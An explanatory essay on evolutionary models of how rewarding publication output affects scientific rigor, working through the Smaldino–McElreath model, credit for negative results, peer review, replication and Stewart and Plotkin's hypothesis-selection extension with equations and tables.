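# Whether selection on scientific output must degrade rigor or can favor good science

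## Why selecting on output is expected to lower rigor

The natural selection of bad science is a hypothesis about why weak methods persist in fields that have known about their weaknesses for decades. Researchers who publish a great deal get jobs, grants and students more easily than those who publish little, and their students and admirers adopt their methods. Careful methods take more time and produce fewer publishable findings, so labs that use them publish less, and over generations such methods become rare. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, named the hypothesis and stated it mathematically.

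Other modelers have since changed the assumptions, usually one or two at a time, and the conclusion does not always hold. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) describe labs that face the same pressure to publish but still settle on high rigor. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the question beyond human researchers by modeling a community in which AI systems can produce convincing manuscripts and reviewers decide how closely to read them. It is hard to see why the models reach different conclusions without knowing exactly what the 2016 argument assumes.

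### Power, false positives and the base rate

Most of these models treat research as the testing of hypotheses that are either true or false. Power is the probability that a study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result, and the false positive rate is the probability that a study of a false hypothesis does. The preprint of the 2016 paper defines power more broadly than a statistics textbook would, as a property of a lab's methods as a whole, of which the statistical test is only a part.

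The base rate is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and it matters more than most people expect. Smaldino, in *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, imagines a lab that tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with a power of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%. The lab can expect 5 positive results from the true hypotheses and 4.5 from the 90 false ones. Nearly half of its positive results are wrong. (Students with scientific training, faced with a version of this problem, most often answered that a positive result was 95% likely to be right.) The share of published positive results that are false is the false discovery rate. With base rate b, power W and false positive rate α, it is

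(1 − b)α / (bW + (1 − b)α)

A low base rate of true hypotheses raises the share of positive results that are false, even when the test is decent, because testing more false hypotheses produces more false positives.

Publication bias means that negative results are less likely to be published than positive ones, or earn less credit when they are. Journals reject some negative results, and many researchers never submit theirs. A lab's published record therefore consists mostly of positive results, and a lab with a high false positive rate has more of these to publish.

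### How methods get passed on

Natural selection requires that traits vary, that the variation affects survival or reproduction, and that the traits are inherited. Research methods loosely meet all three conditions. Labs differ in how they design studies and analyze data, and those differences affect what they publish and therefore who gets hired. Students learn habits from their supervisors and carry them into their own labs, while other researchers copy successful people they may never have met.

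This process requires neither dishonesty nor strategy, since a researcher who sincerely believes in a sloppy procedure passes it on just as well as a cynic does. Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022), in *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, separate two ways in which incentives can change a field. Scientists may notice what is rewarded and adjust their behavior, or, without anyone adjusting, those whose habits happened to be rewarded may end up training the next generation. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe the second, and compare it to the evolution of the giraffe's neck, which lengthened through selection and not because individual giraffes stretched.

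Under selection on output, even an honest, well-taught community would drift toward less rigorous methods, as long as its methods still varied somewhat and the more productive researchers left more successors. Policing and better courses would therefore not be enough to prevent the drift, as they might be if bad methods came only from cheating or misunderstanding statistics.

### The 2016 model

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a community of 100 labs. Each lab has a power, W, and a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Effort is their name for rigor, the care a lab puts into each study. It does two things. It lowers the lab's false positive rate:

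α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

The formula is based on the idea that high power alone takes little effort, because a lab can detect every true hypothesis by declaring all hypotheses true. Telling true hypotheses from false ones takes effort, which e measures. With power W = 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.67 at e = 1 and 0.05 at e = 75.

Effort also slows the lab down. In each time step a lab begins a new study with probability

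h(e) = 1 − η log₁₀(e)

where η sets how much time rigor costs. Smaldino and McElreath use η = 0.2, so a lab at the lowest effort starts a study in every step and a lab at the highest effort in 60% of them. They report that the results hold for any h that falls as effort rises and does not go below zero.

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, one new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative one, and each such publication earns the lab one point. After every time step, the program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the lab with the most accumulated points becomes the parent of a new lab, whether or not its findings were true. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change. Smaldino and McElreath ran each version 50 times, for a million time steps each.

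They first held effort constant and let power vary. Power rose to 1 and the false positive rate rose with it, until every study of every hypothesis came out positive. They call this case unrealistic, since no research group could get away with it, and since outsiders can measure at least some aspects of power. Care is much harder for a referee to observe. So in the second version they fixed power at 0.8, started all labs at e = 75 and let effort vary. Effort fell to its minimum and the false discovery rate climbed. (In further runs they added replication, which slowed the fall without stopping it.)

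### The argument in five premises

Stripped of the simulation, the argument rests on these claims:

1. Methods vary between labs, and new labs inherit them. Wu and colleagues describe two models that alter this. In O'Connor's, from 2019, some labs do risky work that pays well when it succeeds but is hard to repeat, so that success may not pass to a lab's successors. Tiokhin and colleagues argued in 2021 for selecting whole groups instead of individual scientists, so that mentoring and good peer review would also count.

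2. Success is counted output. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, keep selection on publication numbers but add a second gate. Labs need grants to do research, and in one version funders hold a lottery open only to labs whose false positive rate lies below a threshold.

3. Rigor costs time. Stewart and Plotkin, whose conclusion is the most hopeful, keep the 2016 formula for this cost unchanged. Smaldino and colleagues modify the premise in part, since money as well as time limits how many studies their labs can run.

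4. Rigor yields fewer publishable results. Smaldino and colleagues weaken this by letting journals publish negative results. Stewart and Plotkin attack it from another side: in their model effort also helps a lab choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true, so a careful lab may get more positives than a careless one.

5. Errors cost their authors little. The 2016 replication runs already altered this premise by penalizing labs whose findings failed to replicate. Barnett and colleagues (2018), in work that Wu and colleagues summarize, added random audits. Smaldino and colleagues let reviewers stop some false results before publication. Liu and colleagues go a step further and let the reviewers evolve too, so that careful assessment can itself lose out to a quick judgment by appearances.

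Smaldino and McElreath do not claim that premise 2 holds everywhere. They write that publication volume is rarely the only thing that decides a career, and they think this is one reason plenty of good science still gets done. Part of their evidence for the premise is a trend in hiring at the CNRS, the French national research center. The evolutionary biologists it hired in 2005 had published an average of 12.5 papers by then, compared with 22 for those it hired in 2013.

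Newer data make that kind of trend harder to interpret. In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) followed early-career researchers at Western institutions in five science, engineering and health fields through their first ten years of publishing. Between the cohorts that started in 1996–1999 and 2011–2014, papers per researcher rose by 22% to 46%, depending on the field, and authors per paper rose by 39% to 62%. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, with the largest share for the first author and the second largest for the last, output per researcher changed by between −9% and +8%. The one clear rise, in chemistry and materials science, disappeared under other reasonable choices of data and weighting.

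This does not refute premise 2, because the 2016 argument needs labs that publish more than their rivals to leave more successors, and averages over a whole cohort cannot show whether they do. But the model implies that output per lab rises as effort falls, and Leibel finds no general rise. Perhaps rigor has not fallen much since the late 1990s, or had already fallen before then. Or perhaps each paper now takes more work, a possibility that Leibel raises but cannot test with publication records. Researchers can also lengthen their publication lists by collaborating, without doing careless work. The 2016 model leaves this out, although Smaldino and McElreath note that contributing a little to many projects brings more publications than contributing a lot to a few.

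In a blog post titled *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different doubt about the same premise. He thinks scientists are rewarded for impact, not quantity, and that just about anyone would prefer one paper in a top journal to five in lower-tier ones. That seems right for many fields, but rewarding impact does little for rigor because, as Gelman points out, top journals favor new and exciting results, which are often false. Smaldino and McElreath likewise expect that journal prestige would add selection for surprising findings to the pressure they already model.

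### The selection condition

Premises 3 and 4 combine into a single inequality. Let h(e) be the number of studies that a lab with effort e completes per unit of time, and let g(e) be the average credit it earns per study. The lab's output is then

R(e) = h(e) · g(e)

If labs with more output leave more successors, greater rigor spreads wherever a small increase in e raises R. By the product rule, that means

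h′(e)g(e) + h(e)g′(e) > 0

and dividing by h(e)g(e), which is positive, gives

g′(e)/g(e) > −h′(e)/h(e)

The left side is the proportional gain in credit per study from a little more effort, and the right side is the proportional loss in studies completed. Rigor spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss.

In the 2016 model the credit per study is simply the probability of a positive result:

g(e) = bW + (1 − b)W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

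The first term, the true positives, does not depend on effort, while the second, the false positives, shrinks as effort grows, so g′ is negative at every level of effort. The right side of the condition is always positive because rigor takes time. The condition therefore never holds, and a lab always gains by relaxing its standards a little.

Smaldino and McElreath say that their interpretation is robust as long as either negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up a lab's output. The inequality partly supports them, since selection lowers rigor when either h or g falls with effort and the other stays flat. But the claim tacitly assumes that effort does not increase publishable results in some other way. Stewart and Plotkin's labs meet both conditions, because only positive results get published and effort takes time, yet high effort can be stable because it raises g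 by another route.

The condition may hold at one level of effort and fail at another, in which case the level a community ends up with can depend on where it starts. The condition also concerns average output, whereas the 2016 program copies the most successful of ten labs, so luck affects which lab is copied. Without penalties for error, this difference is unimportant because careless labs also have higher average output.

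### Two labs compared

The table applies the 2016 equations to three levels of effort to show how large the advantage of carelessness is. It uses the paper's values of W = 0.8, b = 0.1 and η = 0.2. The output figures and false discovery rates were calculated from those equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Effort | False positive rate | Studies per unit time | Positives per study | Published positives per unit time | False discovery rate |
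|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 75 (careful) | 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 36% |
| e = 15 | 0.20 | 0.765 | 0.26 | 0.199 | 69% |
| e = 1 (careless) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 88% |

(The first two rows correspond to a pair of labs that Smaldino and McElreath compare themselves. Their text gives the efforts as 0.75 and 0.15, evidently a slip for 75 and 15, since only the larger numbers produce the rates they report.)

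Over 100 time steps, the expected lifespan of a lab in the model, the careless lab publishes 68 papers and the careful one about 8, a ratio of about 8.7 to 1. A hiring committee that counts papers would clearly favor the careless lab.

The careless lab's lead is the product of two factors. It runs 1.6 times as many studies (1 for every 0.625 the careful lab runs), and each study is about 5.4 times as likely to end in a positive result. With these numbers, the fourth premise contributes far more to the lead than the third. A reform that eliminated the extra time rigor takes, and changed nothing else, would leave the careless lab well ahead.

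The gain in output from being less careful also grows as e falls. A lab that drops from e = 75 to e = 74 raises its output by about 0.6%, a difference that chance could easily outweigh over a single career. A lab that drops from e = 2 to e = 1 raises its output by about 22%. Rigor in this model should therefore decline slowly at first and then faster.

In the table, the careless lab publishes more true results per unit of time than the careful lab, 0.08 against 0.05, along with 0.60 false ones. It publishes more true results because the model assumes that effort does not affect power, which Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge is unexpected from the standpoint of signal detection theory. In practice, a larger sample or a cleaner measurement usually helps a lab detect real effects too. At this base rate, however, the argument would hold even if care raised power. Only one hypothesis in ten is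 true, so even perfect power would yield 0.1 true positives per study, against the 0.08 that the careful lab already gets. That gain of 0.02 cannot make up for the about 0.56 publishable results per study that the lab gives up by cutting its false positives. A higher base rate could narrow the difference considerably, which is why it matters so much whether labs can influence the base rate of what they test.

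### Are hypotheses true or false at all?

All of this arithmetic treats a hypothesis as either true or false. Gelman agreed with the 2016 paper's general message, but wrote that he hated "the whole 'false positives' thing" and would much prefer a model in which effects vary. In many fields hardly any effect is exactly zero. A treatment may help some people a little, harm others, and do more in one setting than in another, and then it is unclear what it means to say that a given share of findings are false. Gelman said he had spent years quoting John Ioannidis's 2005 claim that most published findings are false before it struck him as meaningless.

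Smaldino replied in the comments that he agreed and thought McElreath would too. Smaldino said the dichotomies of true and false, positive and negative, were ultimately unsatisfying. He and McElreath had used them as a rhetorical device, in the manner of Ioannidis, to bring a familiar idea into population dynamics, and they might be able to switch to a continuum of effects in later work. McElreath also criticized the framework because an effect can be true and repeatable, yet people can learn nothing from it about the phenomenon of interest.

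The concession weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because the selection condition includes only the credit a study earns and the time it takes, not whether its result is true. If effects vary continuously and journals favor large, clear estimates, a lab that runs many small, noisy studies may still earn more credit per year than a lab that measures one effect well. Such studies are quick to run, and those that get published tend to overestimate effects. The damage would then be inflated effect sizes, and the false discovery rate would no longer be the right measure of it. But the premises about time and publishability would also have to hold in this setting, and checking that requires a model. Gelman expected that people who built their own models of the scientific process would reach similar conclusions, but he had not worked out the connection when he wrote his post.

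Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, offer some support from a model that has no true or false hypotheses. Their simulated scientists explore a space with patches of regular structure amid noise. Each scientist has a theory, which is a small neural network fitted to the data collected so far. Scientists with poorly performing theories copy parts of other scientists' theories, and a parameter sets how strongly they prefer theories that seem to perform well. Louis and Dubova compare this apparent performance, on the data in hand, with actual performance on the underlying structure. Across 2,301 simulations, scientists overestimated their own theories, and a stronger preference for apparent success widened the gap between apparent and actual performance. When the scientists tuned their copying to maximize apparent success, actual performance got worse.

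That result extends the general worry that copying whatever looks successful does harm when success is hard to measure. The model behind it is not a continuous version of the 2016 model, because its scientists copy theories rather than methods and face no trade-off between care and the number of papers. The harm comes from exploring too narrow a range of possibilities. Gelman's expectation is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it for premises 3 and 4.

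## Whether publishing negative results makes careful methods win

Journals in the 2016 model accept only positive results, and that rule accounts for most of the careless lab's lead. The obvious remedy is to publish negative results too. The published record might then become more accurate, because readers would see the studies that found nothing. Careful methods might also spread, because careful labs correctly find nothing more often than careless ones do and would get some credit for it. But the record could improve without careful methods spreading, since journals can publish all of careless labs' results without making anyone more careful.

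### The effect on the published record

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a community comes to accept a claim as fact. Researchers repeatedly test one claim, and journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. After each publication, readers use Bayes' rule to update the probability they assign to the claim. They know how often the tests err, but they don't allow for the missing negative results. Testing stops when the probability is close enough to 1 for the community to accept the claim as fact, or close enough to 0 for the community to drop it.

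Suppose tests have a false positive rate of 0.05 and a power of 0.6. A positive result is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12. A negative result multiplies them by 0.42 (0.4 divided by 0.95), so it takes almost three published negatives to cancel one positive. If the claim is false, 19 tests in 20 come out negative, which is more than enough if most of them are published. But if journals publish very few of them, belief in the false claim rises on average with every publication. With these error rates and a demanding standard of evidence, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim would probably become accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. For comparison, they cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator,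 in which 37 of 38 positive studies had been published, but only 3 of 24 negative studies had been published as negative.

Negative results often become easier to publish once a claim is widely believed, because by then they are surprising. When Nissen and colleagues added this to the model, far fewer false claims were accepted as facts. Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. If each publication moves belief in the wrong direction on average, a longer series of publications makes the wrong outcome more certain.

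All of this assumes that readers know the true false positive rate. When Nissen and colleagues let the actual rate exceed the reported one, as happens when researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked, false claims could become accepted as facts even if journals published everything. By their equations, with a power of 0.8 and readers who assume a false positive rate of 5%, belief in a false claim rises on average once the actual rate passes about 36%, even if every result is published. The careless lab in the 2016 model has a rate of 67%. So publishing everything protects the record only while methods remain fairly good, which depends on what selection favors.

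McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, modeled researchers who either test new hypotheses or replicate published ones. Each hypothesis has a tally, the number of published positive findings minus the number of published negative ones. McElreath and Smaldino proved that if true hypotheses and replications are both rare, and the false positive rate is lower than the false negative rate, withholding some negative findings about new hypotheses raises the share of hypotheses with a given tally that are true. Withholding negative replications raises that share only if the false positive rate exceeds one half.

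They compare replication to chromatography, which separates pigments that travel along paper at different speeds. Repeated testing moves true hypotheses toward high tallies and false ones toward low tallies. If journals also publish every new hypothesis that failed its first test, the literature fills up with hypotheses that are nearly all false. Replicators in the basic model choose their targets at random, so most of their effort goes to these hypotheses. A first positive result works as a screen, and a negative replication is informative because it tests a hypothesis that passed.

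McElreath and Smaldino suspect that their model exaggerates this advantage, because it leaves out the effort that researchers waste when they unknowingly repeat one another's unpublished failures. They also think full publication may be best where false positives are rare or there are few hypotheses to test. Nissen and colleagues object to the tally itself, because a single negative result gives the same tally, −1, as four negatives and three positives. If false positives are very rare and false negatives common, the three positives are strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. Hiding some results can help readers who see only the tally, but it would not help readers who see both counts.

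The objection is good, but the practical disagreement is fairly small. Nissen and colleagues follow a single claim through repeated tests, so nearly all their negative results are the kind that McElreath and Smaldino also want published. They still disagree about the first negative result on a hypothesis nobody has heard of. Nissen and colleagues accept that publishing these results can have a drawback if researchers have to search through a larger literature.

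### The case for publishing selectively

De Winter and Happee (2013), in *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective*, based their argument on that drawback. They simulated researchers who repeatedly measure the same effect, with 50 subjects per study and a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations. They compared publishing every study with publishing a study only if its estimate differs significantly from the average of everything published so far. After 40 publications, the selective policy gave the more accurate average, with a standard deviation of 0.0170 across 5,000 runs, against 0.0222 for publishing everything. Publishing everything required 68 publications to match the selective policy's accuracy.

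But researchers had to run about 704 studies to produce those 40 selective publications. If all 704 had appeared, the standard deviation would have been 0.0053. De Winter and Happee report this, but argue for comparing by number of publications because reviewers and editors can handle only so many papers. They also assume that researchers test against the current consensus and try to overturn it, which corrects errors in the published record. When the simulated researchers tested against zero instead, as researchers in many fields do, the published average stayed about 0.10 too high however many papers appeared. De Winter and Happee say their assumption probably fails in many fields, so they don't encourage selective publication.

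Van Assen, van Aert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results* that a researcher sees one literature, not 5,000 simulated ones, and has to judge the precision of the average from the papers in it. Selective publication makes the results in those papers vary more than the results of the underlying studies. After 40 publications, a researcher would calculate a standard error of 0.051 under selective publication and 0.023 when everything is published. Strictly speaking, this shows that the selective literature looks less reliable than it is, since its average was closer to the truth.

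Their point about resources is stronger. Selective publication requires 17.6 times as many studies to produce the same number of papers. Van Assen and colleagues also tried a case with no true effect, in which researchers stop once they can rule out an effect of 0.2 or more. This took about 4 studies with full publication, but about 8 papers drawn from 114 studies with selective publication. So publishing selectively makes sense only if reading and reviewing a paper takes far more resources than doing the research in it, and if researchers keep attacking the consensus. Neither seems likely in most of experimental science.

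### Credit for negative results in the two-lab comparison

A more complete record does not show that careful labs are doing any better. To see whether they are, let a positive result earn one point, as before, and let a negative result earn v points. If P(e) is the probability that a study by a lab with effort e comes out positive, the average credit per study becomes

g(e) = P(e) + v(1 − P(e))

The table applies this to the careless lab (e = 1) and the careful lab (e = 75) from the 2016 model, with all other values unchanged. The figures were calculated from the model's equations.

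| Credit for a negative result (v) | Careless lab, credit per unit time | Careful lab, credit per unit time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.1 |
| 2.65 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.0 |

Even a little credit for negative results greatly reduces the careless lab's lead. At v = 1, where publication bias is gone, the lead falls from 8.7 to 1.6. Some lead remains because rigor still takes time. Every study now earns one point whatever it finds, so the lab that completes the most studies wins. Extra effort doesn't raise the credit per study, so the selection condition fails at every level of effort. Rigor would still decline, though more slowly than in the original model.

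The careful lab matches the careless one only when a negative result earns about 2.65 times as much credit as a positive one (v = 2.65). A hiring committee seems unlikely to adopt that rule, and a lab could exploit it by testing hypotheses it already knew to be false. The rule wouldn't preserve high rigor either, because a lab with an effort of about 12 and a false positive rate of about 0.24 would earn about 11% more than both the careful lab and the careless one. Even if only negative results earned credit, output would be highest at an effort of about 26, where the false positive rate is 0.13. Beyond that point, extra care prevents too few false positives to make up for the time it takes.

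### When the record improves and the labs do not

In their 2019 simulations, Smaldino and colleagues made it easier for careful labs to compete by leaving out the extra time that rigor takes. They left it out partly because nobody knows how much time that is, and acknowledged that including it would probably make reforms look less effective. Labs started with a false positive rate of 0.05, which could change slightly each time a new lab copied an old one. Journals published negative results with probability p.

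Unless funders also favored rigor, publishing more negative results did little until p was close to 1, and careful labs could compete effectively only at p = 1. At that point, the model's rules imply that careful and careless labs publish equally often, because every study yields exactly one publication and careful studies take no longer. Selection then favors neither kind of lab.

To favor careful labs, something has to make errors less publishable than correct results. In the same simulations, reviewers stopped an erroneous result with probability r. For a false hypothesis, a lab with false positive rate α publishes

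α(1 − r) + (1 − α)p

results per study, where the first term counts false positives that get past the reviewers and the second counts correct negatives. Lowering α raises this total only if p is greater than 1 − r, or in other words if

p + r > 1

True hypotheses don't change the comparison, because α doesn't affect them. This inequality does not appear in the 2019 paper, but it follows from the paper's rules and fits what Smaldino and colleagues observed. Better review and publishing negative results each had to be nearly perfect to help much alone. Together, they worked at lower, though still high, levels.

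The requirement becomes stricter when rigor again takes extra time. In the two-lab comparison, if journals published every correct negative result, reviewers would have to stop about 65% of erroneous results for the careful lab to catch up with the careless one. Smaldino and colleagues doubt that reviewers from labs that do shoddy work could stop that many.

In almost every combination Smaldino and colleagues tried, the published record improved much more than the labs did. The false discovery rate fell because reviewers filtered out some errors and correct negative results diluted the rest, but the labs' average false positive rate stayed high in most settings. Smaldino and colleagues worry that such a system is fragile, because the labs would quickly go back to filling the record with errors if journals dropped the policies that keep them out.

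### Whether less publication bias brings more replication

In *Publish without Bias or Perish without Replications*, Ventura (2022) proposes that publishing negative results could improve methods indirectly. He argues that reducing publication bias would lead more researchers to replicate other people's work, and that researchers who expect others to check their findings have a reason to be careful.

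His model has two kinds of researchers. Discovery researchers test new hypotheses, publish at rate p_N and earn credit c_N per publication. Confirmation researchers retest known hypotheses, publish at rate p_R and earn c_R each time, whether or not the original finding holds up. New findings earn more credit apiece, but replications are easier to publish. The share x of each kind of researcher changes according to the replicator equation, a standard description of selection in a very large population:

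ẋ_i = x_i(w_i − w̄)

Here w_i is the fitness of kind i, meaning how readily researchers of that kind produce more like themselves through students and imitators, and w̄ is the average fitness. A kind becomes more common when its fitness is above average.

If fitness were just credit times publication rate, the kind with the higher product would take over completely. Ventura adds competition for jobs, grants and journal space, so that researchers of one kind earn less as their kind becomes more common:

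w_N = c_N p_N / x_N and w_R = c_R p_R / x_R

The average fitness is then c_N p_N + c_R p_R. At equilibrium both kinds must have this fitness, which gives the share of confirmation researchers as

x_R* = c_R p_R / (c_N p_N + c_R p_R)

The equilibrium is stable because a kind of research that grows beyond its equilibrium share earns less than average and shrinks back. Dividing by frequency in effect gives each kind a fixed total of credit, and researchers divide between the kinds in proportion to those totals. Coexistence therefore follows almost immediately from how Ventura represents competition. He also considers researchers who do both kinds of work. Their share of the population can vary, but by his equations the total amount of confirmation work at equilibrium stays the same.

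Ventura models publication bias by giving discovery researchers credit c₊ for a positive result and less credit, c₋, for a negative one. If a share q of their publications is positive, their average credit is qc₊ + (1 − q)c₋, which replaces c_N in the equilibrium. Less publication bias means a lower q, so discovery researchers earn less credit on average and more researchers do confirmation work. With the values from his figures (c₊ = 2, c₋ = 0.5, c_R = 1, p_R = 1) and p_N = 0.5, confirmation researchers make up 50% of the population when all discovery publications are positive, and 62% when half are.

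However, Ventura holds p_N constant while q falls, so each negative result that a discovery researcher publishes replaces a positive one. That is reasonable if journals have a fixed number of slots, but many proposals for publishing negative results would add them to the positive results that already appear. Discovery research would then earn more in total, and the share of confirmation researchers would fall. In the same example, a discovery researcher who keeps publishing 0.5 positive results per unit of time and adds 0.5 negative ones earns 1.25 instead of 1, and the share of confirmation researchers drops from 50% to 44%. So the model supports Ventura's conclusion only where negative results replace positive ones.

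The further claim that more replication leads to better original work is an assumption. The equations don't represent the quality of a study. Discovery researchers have no level of effort and no false positive rate, and they lose nothing when a replication contradicts them. Ventura calls the model a "how-possibly" explanation and says that it cannot show whether reducing publication bias actually improves research practices. The claim may still be right, but supporting it requires a model in which failed replications penalize the original researchers, as they did in some of the 2016 runs.

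### When studies are cheap to start

Credit for negative results can also make methods worse. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists who compete to publish first. The trait under selection is sample size. A larger sample gives a study more power but takes longer to collect, so a rival is more likely to publish the same finding first. Rewarding priority led to smaller samples in the simulation.

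They hadn't expected that larger rewards for negative results would lower quality too. Tiokhin's essay *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* explains why. In the model, a publication earns the same credit whatever the study's power. Scientists have a reason to collect samples large enough to detect a real effect when negative results earn little credit. If negative results earn more, a small study that misses the effect still brings a fair amount of credit, and the scientist can start the next one sooner. Many of the resulting negative findings are false.

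The errors here are false negatives, unlike the false positives of the 2016 model. But the incentive is much the same as at v = 1 in the two-lab comparison, because scientists in both cases earn credit for finishing studies and have little reason to do them well. The small studies would also harm the scientific record. Nissen and colleagues found that as false negatives become more common, journals have to publish a larger fraction of negative results for readers to tell true claims from false ones.

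Publishing negative results can work against careful methods when studies are cheap and easy to set up and negative results are highly rewarded, according to *How evolution can change science for the better*, an article from the university news service ASU News. Tiokhin and colleagues found that the harm was smaller when studies took more work to start, because a scientist who runs many small studies must repeat that work each time. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, adds to this work. In the model, the extra work is part of preregistration's benefit, though reformers usually regard it as a drawback.

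In the two-lab comparison, the careless lab finishes a study in 1 unit of time and the careful lab in 1.6. If every study also needs 5 units of preparation and negative results earn full credit, the careless lab earns 1.1 times as much credit as the careful lab, down from 1.6 times. If negative results earn no credit, the same preparation time only reduces the ratio from 8.7 to about 6. Preparation time therefore brings the labs close to even only when negative results count, and the careless lab still stays slightly ahead.

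A reviewer quoted by Tiokhin found the paper's major results "a bit inevitable" given the assumptions. That is probably true of the result on negative findings, which depends on scientists getting the same credit whatever their study's statistical power. Journals could change how credit is given by rejecting negative results from studies too small to have found anything. With registered reports, reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are, so journals can turn away studies that are too small before anyone has collected data.

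## How effort spent on choosing hypotheses can sustain rigor

Credit for negative results narrows the careless lab's lead, but at any realistic level of credit, a careful lab still loses more than it gains. Stewart and Plotkin found a way for labs to benefit from being careful without changing what journals publish. In their model, careful labs test hypotheses that are more likely to be true. A lab might find these by reading widely enough to know which ideas fit established results, or by using a formal model to check whether an idea is coherent before anyone spends a year testing it.

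Stewart and Plotkin published the model in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2021. The equations and thresholds below are those of their 2020 preprint.

### What effort does in the revised model

Effort, e, starts at 1 and has no upper limit. The probability that a hypothesis is true when a lab chooses to test it is

p(e) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

Here b₀ is the share of true hypotheses for a lab that makes no effort, and b₁ is the share that a lab approaches as its effort grows. The gap between them measures what a lab can gain from its own work. With b₀ = 0.01 and b₁ = 0.25, p is 1% at e = 1, 13% at e = 2 and 22% at e = 7. Well-developed theory shared across a field would raise b₀ too, so lazy labs would benefit as well.

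The same effort goes into testing. Stewart and Plotkin replace the 2016 formulas for power, W, and the false positive rate, α, with

W(e) = Ve / (1 + γ(e − 1))

α(e) = (V/θ) · (1 + (θ − 1)e) / (1 + (θ − V)(e − 1))

Efficacy, V, is the overall strength of a lab's techniques, and it raises both W and α. At e = 1 both rates equal V, so a lab that makes no effort gets positive results equally often from true and false hypotheses. Since more efficacy always means more publications, selection pushes V to 1, just as it pushed power to 1 in the 2016 model. From then on, as effort grows, the share of true effects a lab detects, W, falls from 1 towards 1/γ, and its false positive rate, α, falls from 1 towards 1/θ. These are the field's technical limits.

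The limits correct a flaw in the 2016 formula, which gives a lab with full power a false positive rate of 1 no matter how much effort it puts in. When Stewart and Plotkin set γ = θ = 1, the flaw returned, and labs became careless even though they could choose their hypotheses.

Effort slows a lab down exactly as it did in the 2016 model. It also makes the lab miss some true effects (if γ is above 1) and removes false positives that the lab could have published. It helps output only by improving the hypotheses.

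### Three simulated communities

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs that competed to publish positive results, at first with no replication. In randomly chosen pairs, one lab copied the other's methods with a probability that depended on how much better the other had done on average over its lifetime. Methods also changed slightly from time to time, with effort moving up or down by one unit. With θ = 25, the lowest false positive rate a lab could reach was 4%. They averaged the results of 1,000 runs of each version.

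In one version of Stewart and Plotkin's model, all hypotheses were weak, true 1% of the time whatever a lab did (b₀ = b₁ = 0.01). Effort fell to its minimum, and labs ended up reporting every hypothesis as true. The same happened when all hypotheses were strong, true 25% of the time (b₀ = b₁ = 0.25). When labs could choose between weak and strong hypotheses (b₀ = 0.01, b₁ = 0.25), effort rose from its starting level and the false positive rate settled close to the 4% limit.

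So of the labs with good hypotheses, only those that had to work for them stayed careful. The table shows how this happens by giving the number of positive results a lab publishes per unit of time. I calculated these numbers from Stewart and Plotkin's equations with V = 1, η = 0.2 (the value used in 2016 for how much effort slows a lab) and, for simplicity, γ = 1, which means that careful labs miss no true effects.

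| Effort (e) | False positive rate | Output, weak hypotheses only | Output, strong hypotheses only | Output, choice through effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.7 | 9.4% | 0.098 | 0.306 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 0.062 | 0.267 | 0.199 |
| 7 | 4.7% | 0.047 | 0.237 | 0.210 |
| 20 | 4.2% | 0.038 | 0.208 | 0.200 |

If all hypotheses are weak, or all are strong, output falls steadily as effort (e) rises, so a lab can always publish more by reducing its effort slightly. If labs can choose their hypotheses, output falls to a minimum at about e = 1.7, then rises to a peak near e = 7. Labs with only strong hypotheses publish more than labs that have to choose at every level of effort above 1. But labs compete within their own community, so selection depends on whether a slightly more careful lab publishes more than its neighbors.

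### Why the choice has to cost effort

The selection condition weighs gains in credit per study against losses in studies completed. Credit per study is now g = pW + (1 − p)α, and a little more effort changes it at the rate

g′ = p′(W − α) + pW′ + (1 − p)α′

The last two terms can't be positive, because effort never raises W and always lowers α. Stewart and Plotkin added the first term. When a lab replaces a false hypothesis with a true one, the chance of a positive result rises from α to W, and p′ is the rate at which such replacements increase with effort. If b₀ = b₁, then p′ is zero and the condition fails at every level of effort, as it did in the 2016 model.

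At an effort level of e = 3, a lab that can choose its hypotheses gains credit per study at a rate of 7.8% per unit of effort, while the number of studies it completes falls at 3.2%, so more effort raises its total credit. A lab with only strong hypotheses loses credit per study at 2.4%, and the number of studies it completes also falls at 3.2%.

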